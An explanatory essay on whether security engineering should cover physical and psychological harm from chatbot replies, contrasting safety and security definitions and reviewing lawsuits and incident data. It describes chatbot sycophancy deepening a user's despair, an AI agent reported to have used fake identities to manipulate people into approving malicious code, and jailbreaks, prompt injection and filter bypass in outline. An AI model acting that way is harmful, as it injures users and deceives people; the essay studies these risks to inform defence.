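# Whether Security Engineering Should Protect People from Harmful AI Outputs as Well as Protect Data

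## What security engineering protects and what a harmful output is

Security engineering is the work of designing, testing and running systems so that they keep working as intended when someone tries to misuse or attack them. Banks and armed forces drove much of its early growth, and they mostly wanted to protect information such as account balances, plans and the names of sources. The field has since spread to hospitals, cars and household devices, but the first terms newcomers learn still describe information and the computers that hold it. Those terms are a poor fit for one risk of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots, which can harm their users, for instance by encouraging self-harm or confirming a delusion, even when there is no attacker and no data has been lost or stolen. Specialists disagree about whether security engineering should cover such harms, partly because they define a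 few basic terms differently.

### A data breach in the field's own terms

In August 2022 hackers broke into systems belonging to Advanced, a company that supplies software to the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and other care providers. They got in through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication, which requires an extra check besides a password, often a code on a phone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, investigated and reported in *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) that the hackers took personal information on 79,404 people. For 890 people receiving care at home, this included details of how to get into their homes.

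The attack also involved ransomware, malicious software that typically locks files until the victim pays. *ICO fines IT firm for data breach* (Tonkin, 2025) reported that the incident affected a dozen NHS trusts in England and left doctors and other staff unable to open patient records. The ICO had planned to fine the company £6.09 million but settled on £3,076,320.

An *asset* is whatever needs protecting, in this case the patient records and the systems that delivered them to clinicians. The *adversary* is the party that deliberately tries to make a system fail or do damage, in this case the hackers. The glossary entry *adversary*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes organisations and governments. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the information or the service. The unprotected account was one, and the ICO also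 found that Advanced did not scan its systems comprehensively for weaknesses or patch them adequately. A *control* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Multi-factor authentication is a control, and the hackers got in because Advanced had installed it on many of its systems but not all. Security teams bring these elements together in a *threat model*, a structured account of what they want to protect, what could go wrong and how, and what they will do about it.

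*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the European training text *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, sorts security controls by function. Preventive controls such as encryption stop an incident before it happens, and deterrent controls discourage the attacker from trying. Detection controls raise the alarm, deflection controls lure the attacker towards a decoy, mitigation controls limit the damage, and recovery controls restore normal service. Every control has gaps, so teams use several, hoping that one will stop an attack that another misses.

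Security controls are usually described as preserving the *CIA triad* of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents § 3552* defines information security by the same three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see or disclose the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that the people who need it can get it promptly and reliably. The attack on Advanced compromised the confidentiality of the stolen records and the availability of records that clinicians needed. The ICO reported no altered records. If the hackers had changed a dose or deleted an allergy from a record, they would have compromised integrity too.

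People were at risk throughout. Someone might use a list of ways into 890 homes, and a doctor without a patient's record may make a bad decision. Security engineers have always cared about such risks. In a breach of this kind, the danger reaches people through the data, so protecting the data does much to protect the people. A chatbot, however, can harm people even when the data is secure.

### What "data protection" covers

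To an engineer, data protection roughly means the triad of keeping information secret, correct and available. Lawyers use the term more broadly. The full title of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, refers to the protection of "natural persons with regard to the processing of personal data", where a natural person is a human rather than a company. The ICO's *Guide to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* lists security as only one of the regulation's principles, alongside lawfulness, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose that justified collecting it), data minimisation, accuracy, storage limits and accountability. It also has a long list of individual rights, including the rights to see one's data, correct it, have it erased and object to its use.

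The security principle covers accidents as well as hacking. *Security principle under the UK GDPR* describes a duty to prevent personal data from being "accidentally or deliberately compromised", so a company can be in breach if an employee leaves a laptop on a train. The ICO's *Security outcomes* names the CIA triad and adds access limits, resilient systems and regular testing. Article 15 of the European Union's separate AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure a suitable level of cybersecurity, as the European training text notes.

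An accident can breach the legal security duty, so a failure can be in scope even without an attacker. The GDPR exists to protect people, but only with regard to data about them. A company that keeps a user's conversations with a chatbot has duties over how it stores, uses and shares them, but the security principle does not cover whether the chatbot's replies were good for the person who read them.

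### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The model takes in the conversation so far, along with any hidden instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service), and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Suppose that after the words "You sound" the model gives "exhausted" a probability of 50%, "sad" 30% and "angry" 20%. Two runs on the same message may then differ at the third word, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the replies can differ greatly. Engineers can reduce this variation by having the software always choose the most likely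 token, but most chatbots keep some randomness.

A chatbot predicts its next reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has spent an hour agreeing that things look bleak, another bleak reply becomes more likely. Some products also carry notes from one conversation into the next.

Randomness matters more as the number of users grows. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that a behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide. At a billion interactions a day, it would occur about a thousand times. A tester who gets fifty good replies to the same prompt has learned little about an event that rare.

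Microsoft also explains that conventional software treats outside input as data, whereas a language model receives instructions and conversation in a single stream and may act on either. Two kinds of attack depend on this. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. *Prompt injection* is text that a third party plants, perhaps in a web page or an email, and that a model obeys as if it came from its user or operator. Writers in the field use these terms loosely. For example, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for an attack that makes a model bypass its own safety filters, which others would call a jailbreak.

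### Human-safety harm

Writers on AI use "harmful output" for many things. Microsoft's examples include biased outputs, misinformation and offensive language. The dispute about security engineering concerns a narrower kind, *human-safety harm*, which is physical or psychological injury to a person that a model's output causes or worsens. A harmful output, in this sense, is one that causes or worsens such an injury or is likely to.

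The definition requires an injury, so a crude joke that the reader shrugs off does not qualify, and neither does an output that only leaves someone in a low mood for an evening, though nobody can say exactly where low mood ends and psychological injury begins. The injury must also come from the output. If a criminal steals chat logs and blackmails the user, the user suffers, but not because of what the model wrote to them. Some outputs both breach confidentiality and risk injury, as when a chatbot gives a stalker someone's home address.

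The word "worsens" matters because many people who talk to a chatbot about despair were in despair before they opened it. A definition that required the chatbot to be the sole cause would exclude nearly every case. But with "worsens" in the definition, someone has to judge how the person would have fared without the chatbot, or with a better one, and that is seldom easy to establish.

Harm can also build up over many replies. A sympathetic sentence that is kind on its own can become part of a harmful pattern after two hundred others like it. A person who read the replies one at a time might object to none of them.

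### A teenager and a chatbot

The following case is invented. Real cases are messier, and their facts are often in dispute. A sixteen-year-old starts using a general-purpose chatbot for homework, then begins talking to it about being lonely. The conversations go on for months, and the teenager grows more distressed. The chatbot at first offers encouragement and suggests talking to someone, but it increasingly agrees that school is pointless, that people let you down, and that life is probably hopeless. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. By the end the teenager is in danger and, by stipulation, the chatbot's replies have made things worse.

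The teenager is using their own account in the ordinary way and has not tried to jailbreak the chatbot. Nobody has broken in or planted text for it to read.

An auditor who checked only the three properties of the triad would find nothing wrong with the system. Confidentiality holds because only the teenager and the company's authorised systems have had access to the conversations. Integrity holds because the model is the one the company released, its instructions are as the company wrote them, and the stored conversations match what the teenager and the model wrote. Availability holds because the service answered every time, including on nights when a dropped connection might have been better for the teenager.

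When a company's chatbot tells a distressed child that life is hopeless, the reply is harmful but does not breach integrity. The US statute defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It includes authenticity and nonrepudiation, which mean roughly that information is genuine and that its sender cannot later deny having sent it. A newly generated reply modifies nothing, and this reply did come from the company's chatbot. The European training text gives some support to a broader reading, because it says that information must not only stay unaltered but also "remain reliable for its intended use", and the company surely did not intend its chatbot to say this. But the text illustrates integrity with tampering, as when someone alters the data on which a hospital bases its treatment decisions. If integrity covered every unreliable reply, a wrong date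 in a history essay would also be a security failure.

Other official definitions of *asset* are broader. NIST lists nine, and several include people. But one of these covers people whom organisations employ, and another covers "personnel" who help an organisation achieve its business purposes, which seems to mean staff rather than a teenage customer. A third covers anything that has value to a person or organisation, which clearly includes a user's health.

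The entries in NIST's *vulnerability* vary just as much. One requires a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which rules the chatbot out. Another requires only a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger "to produce an adverse effect", and a chatbot that gradually starts agreeing with a lonely user when they keep talking to it meets that description. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software weaknesses, requires behaviour that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so whether the chatbot qualifies depends on what the company has put into its policy. The US statute could also cover the chatbot, because its definition of an incident includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, even when confidentiality, integrity and availability are unaffected.

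The glossaries do not settle whether the teenager's case belongs to security, because official definitions support either answer. It is clearer to keep "vulnerability" for weaknesses that threaten the triad, because the broadest definition makes the chatbot's behaviour a security problem before anyone has argued that it should be one.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that security engineering should cover human-safety harm comes in three strengths, and they ask for very different things.

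Security engineers should be responsible for preventing this harm. The security team would answer for the teenager's conversations as it does for a breach, with the budget to prevent such cases and the blame when it fails. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) goes some way towards this by listing harmful or deceptive outputs among the threats to AI systems, alongside prompt injection and tampering with training data. But a shared list does not settle which team handles each threat, so a company could adopt this one and still divide the work between teams.

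Security engineers should share their methods and an incident process with whoever is responsible for dealing with the harm. In many companies that would be trust and safety, which handles abuse, harmful content and user protection. Its staff would decide what a dangerous conversation looks like, security engineers would help model and test for the danger, and the two teams would respond to alarms together. Microsoft leans this way, calling threat modelling for AI a shared responsibility across engineering, product and design rather than a job reserved for security teams.

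Security engineers should cover human-safety harm only where an attack leads to it. This fits Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They accept that a successful attack can harm users, but they assign harm without an attacker to safety. The sixteen-year-old's case then falls outside security. It would count as a security case if a stranger had hidden instructions in a web page for the chatbot to encourage despair, and the chatbot had read the page and followed them. If a teenager jailbroke the chatbot and then came to harm from its replies, the case would be borderline because the attacker and the victim would be the same person.

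## Whether harm to a user is a safety failure or a security failure

In everyday English "safe" and "secure" mean almost the same thing, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. Engineers distinguish safety from security, but how they do so varies by industry. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compares how specialists in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications define the two words, and finds overlaps and inconsistencies.

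The labels matter because organisations divide up work by them. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow a risk management process for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still needed to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. A chatbot company could have the opposite gap, with a capable security team but nobody responsible for preventing its chatbot from harming a lonely sixteen-year-old when no attacker is involved.

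### Drawing the line by direction

One way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, including human lives, the natural environment and property. It defines security as preventing people or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system and compromising the CIA triad. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, draws the same contrast, which it credits to Bloomfield and Rushby, but warns that it is not a complete definition.

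By this test, the teenager's case is a safety failure, because the harm goes from the system, which is the chatbot, to a person outside it. The test does not depend on what anyone intended.

Khlaaf's definition of security does not strictly require an attacker either. She describes the outside dangers as "often" adversarial, which leaves room for accidents such as a flood in a data centre. Her definition excludes the teenager's case because the harm is not to the system.

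She also separates safety from whether a system does what its makers want. In her example, a self-driving car has a requirement to get into the right lane for a turn. It also has a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users, travelling at legal speeds, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and break the second. In the same way, a company might want an agreeable chatbot, build one, and find that its agreeableness harms some of its users. Security engineers usually aim to keep systems working as intended, which does not help when the intended behaviour causes the harm.

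Safety engineers look for *hazards*, conditions in which a system can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Khlaaf treats a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability as a possible hazard or cause of one. A safety assessment can therefore include a threat model, which she prefers to expanding threat models to cover every kind of harm.

### Drawing the line by intent

Lin and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by intent. They define security as resilience against intentional attacks, and safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing *unintended* harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They include psychological harm, so the teenager's case is a safety failure under their definition too.

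Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Suppose it reads "Take 15 mg". Noise on the line might change a digit, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. A simple checksum might add up the digits, giving 1 + 5 = 6. Bob adds up the digits he receives and compares his total with hers. If noise has turned 15 into 75, he gets 12 instead of 6 and knows that something went wrong. Lin and colleagues use the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which catches many more errors than adding digits. Alice sends the message m with S = CRC(m), and Bob tests whether CRC(m′) = S for the message m′ that he receives.

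Now suppose that Eve intercepts the message, changes the dose to 75 mg, and replaces the checksum with 12. Bob's total matches, so he takes the wrong dose. The checksum fails because anyone can calculate it. To stop Eve, Alice attaches a message authentication code (MAC), S = MAC(m, k), which depends on both the message m and a secret key k that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the dose, but without the key she cannot calculate the code for her new message. Bob recalculates the code with his copy of the key, sees that it does not match, and rejects the message.

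A dose of 75 mg is equally dangerous to Bob whether noise or Eve caused it, but Alice needs a different defence against each. This is the best argument for distinguishing safety from security by intent, because an engineer who mistakes Eve for noise will choose a defence that Eve can defeat in seconds.

The comparison leaves out mistakes in what the sender writes, which are the ones that matter most with chatbots. If Alice meant to write 15 but wrote 150, the checksum and the MAC will both pass, because Bob received exactly what she sent. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety does cover such mistakes. One of their examples is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of limitations in its training data, an error that neither tool would catch.

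"Unintended" is also ambiguous. When a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, Lin and colleagues call the takeover a security breach and the crash a safety failure. But the hacker intended the crash, so it is a safety failure only if "unintended" means unintended by the people who made or run the car. By that definition, nearly every attack that injures someone is both a safety failure and a security failure, so intent can distinguish the causes of harm but not the harms themselves.

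### Asking both questions

Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by separating direction from intent. They use direction, meaning whether the harm is to a system or from it, to describe what safety and security specialists are trying to achieve, and intent to describe the dangers they usually have in mind. Safety specialists have mostly worried about accidents and security specialists about attackers, but only out of habit, and all four combinations of direction and intent occur. The ransomware attack on Advanced was deliberate harm to a system, and a flood in its data centre would have been accidental harm to one. The teenager suffers unintended harm from a system. That harm would have been deliberate if a stranger had hidden instructions that made the chatbot encourage despair.

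Qi and colleagues want companies and governments to manage safety and security risks in one process that explicitly names both, because one kind of failure can lead to the other. For example, an attacker may disable a safeguard, a security failure that becomes a safety failure when the system then hurts someone. They also worry that vague labels hide omissions. In one developer's 2023 report on its language models, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and only five of "security", and none of those five concerned attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, but it fits their complaint that such reports seldom discuss attacks systematically.

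Chang and colleagues similarly treat safety and security as complementary parts of one framework. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines safety broadly, as covering unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, whether accidental or deliberate, and limits security to protecting the system and its assets. This is close to Khlaaf's division, and it makes explicit that harm to a person is still a safety matter when an attacker causes it.

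Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose the broadest definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They reject narrower definitions that limit the field to future catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. Their main practical argument is that people will prevent more harm if they choose projects and experts purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, without first excluding some because of their subject or method. This is hard to dispute if people can estimate that amount well, but if they can't, a narrower field may have advantages, such as agreed standards for judging evidence.

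Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers both the teenager's case and research on attacks that would harm users. They allow a piece of work to belong to more than one field, so calling the teenager's case a safety failure does not by itself exclude it from security engineering.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the tests of direction and intent to seven cases. Most are hypothetical, but the sixth is based on a real event. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write replies, had used fake online identities during a cybersecurity test to try to get the real people behind a software project to approve malicious code. AISI reported that no human had told the agent to do this.

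| Case | By direction | By intent | What may have no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot deepens a lonely teenager's despair, with no attacker | Safety | Safety | The whole case, if the company has only a security team |
| A chatbot gives a wrong drug dose to someone who asks in good faith | Safety | Safety | The whole case, if the company has only a security team |
| An attacker poisons the training data, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice | Security for the tampering, safety for the advice | Security, and also safety if "unintended" means unintended by the makers | People who followed the advice before anyone found the tampering |
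| A prompt injection makes a companion bot abusive | Security for the injection, safety for the abuse | Security, with the same qualification | The user's welfare after engineers block the injection |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and comes to harm from its replies | Security for the jailbreak, safety for the injury | Security for the jailbreak, safety for the injury he did not intend | A user who is both attacker and victim |
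| An agent tries to manipulate a real person, though no human told it to | Safety for whoever runs the agent, security for the project it targets | Unclear | An apparent attack with no human attacker |
| A company designs a companion bot to keep people talking, knowing that some will get worse | Safety | Not clearly either | Harm that the company foresaw and accepted |

The two tests give the same result for the teenager and the drug dose, the cases with neither an attacker nor a company that foresaw the harm. The results begin to differ with the poisoned data and the prompt injection. Each of these cases has a security part and a safety part under the direction test, but under the intent test it is natural to classify the whole case as a security failure because an attack started it.

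Both approaches can leave people without help. Suppose a prompt injection makes a companion bot abusive for a week. The security team finds the planted text, blocks it and closes the incident, but some of the people the bot abused may still be suffering, and contacting them may be nobody's job. Dividing the case by direction at least makes it clear that the harm to people also needs a response. But it also creates a handover between teams, where a case can get lost.

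Intent is hard to use at the start of an incident because nobody knows it yet. A staff member who sees an abusive reply in a log cannot tell whether a stranger planted the instruction, the user asked for it as a joke, or the model produced it unprompted, and finding out could take days. The direction of the harm is clear straight away, since the reply is aimed at a user. Direction is therefore the better guide to who needs help first, while intent matters more when engineers decide how to stop it happening again.

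The user who jailbreaks the chatbot is a harder case than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues accept that there is a grey area between attackers and ordinary users, because some people try to trick a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. A fifteen-year-old who tells it to play a cruel friend may not think of this as an attack. Qi and colleagues also explain why many security researchers care about jailbreaks even when the replies do little damage. If a company relies on a safeguard, being able to break it is a security failure in itself. Some critics dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making instructions they extract are too naive to use, but the next model's instructions may be better. These are good reasons to fix the safeguard, but they do not lessen the harm to the user.

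Whether the harm is called a safety failure or a security failure could also affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company could be liable if it released a model with no safeguards and someone was harmed. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards for a harmful purpose, a court might decide that the company had not caused the harm. Companies would then have a financial reason to describe injured users as attackers. A definition based on intent makes this too easy when the user is a child in distress.

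AISI's agent is hard to classify by intent for a different reason. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all people or groups of people: hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explicitly excludes the model, defining security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". By that definition, the agent's behaviour was not a security matter for the company that made it, even though it looked like an attack to the people on the receiving end. Asking what the agent intended does not clearly settle the matter, because according to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI knew of no real-world harm from these attempts, so this case is a near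 miss. The case is simpler to classify by direction, as long as one specifies whose system is at stake. The agent was a hazard to people outside it and an external threat to the software project.

The last case in the table may be the most important for companion bots, because it needs neither an attacker nor a mistake. The company has not attacked its own system, so the harm is hard to call a security failure. It is also hard to call the harm "unintended" when the company expected it and went ahead, though a defender of Lin and colleagues could reply that the company wanted the extra use and not the injuries. Khlaaf's definition covers the case without that argument, since it includes harm that arises from what a system is meant to do.

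Direction is the better test of whether a person has suffered a safety failure. It gives an answer in all seven cases, does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and still accounts for the injured person when there is an attacker. But it gives engineers little guidance on what to do next.

### What a definition can settle

Intent is more useful for choosing methods. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a company rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An attacker might trick an AI agent into breaking the rule, or the agent might break it by mistake. Whether the same rule counts as a safety or a security requirement depends on which of these risks one has in mind. Similarly, a rule that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm applies whoever is typing, but testing it against ordinary users is different from testing it against attackers.

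According to Qi and colleagues, safety specialists usually try to reduce the average harm from the messages people are likely to send a chatbot, while security specialists try to reduce the maximum harm from any message, because an attacker will look for the worst one. Qi and colleagues note that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

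A filter that stops 90% of harmful replies is a large improvement for ordinary users, but an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed is 99.5%. Security researchers would therefore consider the filter broken, while safety researchers could reasonably want to keep it. Qi and colleagues similarly say that existing safeguards reduce accidental harm even though attackers can get past them.

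Safety and security can conflict. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on examples of attacks, can make the model harder to fool but less accurate for ordinary users. A chatbot that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak might also turn away a frightened person who has phrased a question badly.

Intent is an imperfect guide to method, however. A distressed user can defeat a safeguard through repeated use without meaning to. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous reply on any one night, someone who talks to it on 200 nights has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one, even if the nights are independent. If the chatbot builds on its own earlier replies, the danger may grow as the conversations go on. This user does not adapt to the defences as an attacker would, but a test that averages over single messages will still understate the risk to them. The engineer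 therefore needs to know how persistently someone will test the system and whether they will change tactics, and knowing whether they are an attacker only roughly answers those questions.

A definition cannot settle who should do the work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but organises its material by shared defences, grouping safety with robustness and security with privacy. Similarly, a company could sensibly accept Khlaaf's definition and still ask its security engineers to test for harm to users, if those engineers were the best at it.

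Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This also assumes that people will prevent more harm if they work together, which may not be true in every company. A large team can share knowledge, but it can also neglect the problems that its managers understand least. Whoever takes on the teenager's case will need the right skills, enough money and the authority to delay a product, and calling the case a safety failure does not provide them.

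## What is known about chatbots harming their users

The lonely sixteen-year-old is fictional, but several families have told American courts similar stories about their own children. Their lawsuits often draw on chat logs, so they contain some of the most detailed evidence that chatbots injure people. This evidence is one-sided, because the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote. Surveys, incident databases, company statistics and experiments also provide evidence, but few can show that a chatbot caused an injury.

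### The lawsuits

None of the rulings described below weighed evidence from both sides, which a court would have to do before finding that a chatbot caused an injury. When a judge lets a lawsuit proceed, this usually means only that the plaintiff would have a legal case if the allegations were true. A settlement normally ends the dispute without anyone deciding whether the allegations are true.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, so the court made no finding about what the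 chatbot did to her son.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Garcia court decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq says the court left the question open, but National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated it as one because the allegations concerned specific design features. This matters because American product liability law has traditionally covered products and not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its own filings. The court also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's outputs were speech protected by the US Constitution.

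In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this. Its response, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes any harm at least partly to the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The case already makes it a practical legal question whether a distressed user is misusing the system.

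In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with eleven similar cases. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. Courts coordinate cases to avoid repeating work or contradicting one another, and doing so doesn't indicate which side is right. Of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request, five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves.

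One of the coordinated cases concerns a woman killed by her son, who then killed himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The son's estate is suing separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that suit merely because the state case existed. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the judge's reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is a different question from whether it caused the son's. The mother's case shows that a chatbot could endanger someone who never used it.

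Plaintiffs filed thirteen more suits against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them on behalf of states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can often prove that a claim was misleading without proving that the product injured a particular person, so these suits could succeed without settling whether the product caused injuries. The states also object to the collection of children's data and to AI agents that commit computer crimes. Their complaints therefore combine data protection, attacks and human safety, which companies may assign to different teams.

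One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at fifteen. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says he had no history of mental illness and ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If this is true, it weakens the common objection that users were already ill. But this is only the plaintiffs' account, and families do not always know how a teenager feels. The case was still in dispute on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

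In a suit filed on 27 October, the parents of a 31-year-old woman with severe epilepsy allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking a medicine that prevented seizures. A medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that her neurologist would not have considered stopping the medicine, given her medical history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model involved was an older one that is no longer available. Doctors understand the danger of stopping such a medicine much better than they understand how months of conversation affect someone's mood. The parents would still have to show that their daughter would have kept taking the medicine without ChatGPT's advice, and no court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service reported them.

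People who suffer psychologically but have no physical injury may find it harder to sue. Mondaq describes a 2025 online gambling case in which a federal court dismissed claims about addiction because New York's product liability law requires physical injury. A chatbot user who spends months in a delusion and then recovers might face the same obstacle in New York, although other states may treat such claims differently.

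### What users report

Lawsuits tend to involve death or severe illness. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 FAccT conference, covers a wider range of harm. It draws on a survey of 283 adults in the United States who had lived experience of mental health problems and had been through a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. Their responses included 290 usable accounts of what they had been doing, what the chatbot did and how it affected them.

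Two researchers labelled about a quarter of the answers and drafted a set of categories. Four researchers then refined the set, and the whole team agreed on a final list of 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts. The team also checked the categories in workshops with seven people who had lived experience. The behaviours include misinformation, demeaning comments, persuasion and harmful suggestions.

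The list of contexts is especially useful for security engineers because whether a reply is dangerous can depend on who receives it. One participant described a chatbot giving potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. A tester who sees only the plans may find nothing wrong with them. Security scanners usually look for weaknesses in the system, but the danger in this case also depends on facts about the user, which the system may not know.

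In about half of the accounts, the experience interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more. The researchers accepted only people who had already had a bad experience, so these figures do not measure how common such effects are among all chatbot users. The survey dates from 2024, so it describes older models.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about chatbot addiction and one about the dangers of AI. They used language models to sort posts by theme. Addiction and dependency accounted for about 15% of the classified posts, and mental-health harms and harmful outputs for about 5%. This suggests that people on these forums worry more about becoming dependent on chatbots than about individual harmful replies. But people join such forums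 because they are already worried, and many posts concern future AI rather than anything a chatbot has done to the writer.

### Sorting and counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 of its cases to identify six ways harm occurs, then checked the categories against a random sample of 200. She works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The chatbot examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from her sample.

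| Mechanism | What happens | Example with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | A bot talks people into a scam, as its makers intended |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developers' intentions | A user gets help with threatening a former partner |
| Attack | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Planted text makes a companion bot abusive |
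| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or shows bias | A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system together fail to prevent harm | A counsellor trusts a chatbot's summary and misses a warning |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has unintended effects | A homework assistant becomes a lonely teenager's main confidant |

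The first three mechanisms are intentional and the last three are not, though Hoffmann accepts that intention is a matter of degree. A company that ignores obvious risks to its users falls between harm by design and integration harm. Outsiders rarely know what the company knew, so Hoffmann treats such cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Hoffmann writes that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but "do nothing to address integration harms". If so, a security team could not protect the teenager by applying its usual controls more thoroughly. Her claim is less convincing for methods such as threat modelling, which a team could adapt to dangers that involve no attacker.

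The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the same database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a copy from June 2026 containing 1,498 incidents. Of these, 42 (2.8%) fall under human-computer interaction, the heading that covers unsafe reliance on AI, and 112 (7.5%) fall under privacy and security. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involved malicious actors.

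These numbers are only weak evidence that harm to users is a smaller problem than harm to data. The tracker lists each incident under one main heading, so a chatbot's dangerous reply to a distressed user might be among the 314 incidents under system failures. It also rates the severity of every incident on ten kinds of harm, none of them psychological: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. A death could receive a high physical rating, but a delusion that ended without physical injury would have no obvious category.

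Neither study can give a rate of harm, which would require knowing how many people a chatbot harmed and how many used it over the same period. The database depends largely on journalists, who are more likely to report a lawsuit or a death than months of growing isolation. Hoffmann adds that the effects of AI companions on relationships rarely appear as separate incidents. A rise in reports could therefore mean more harm, more users or more press interest. Both studies draw on the same database, so agreement between them would not correct for what the database leaves out.

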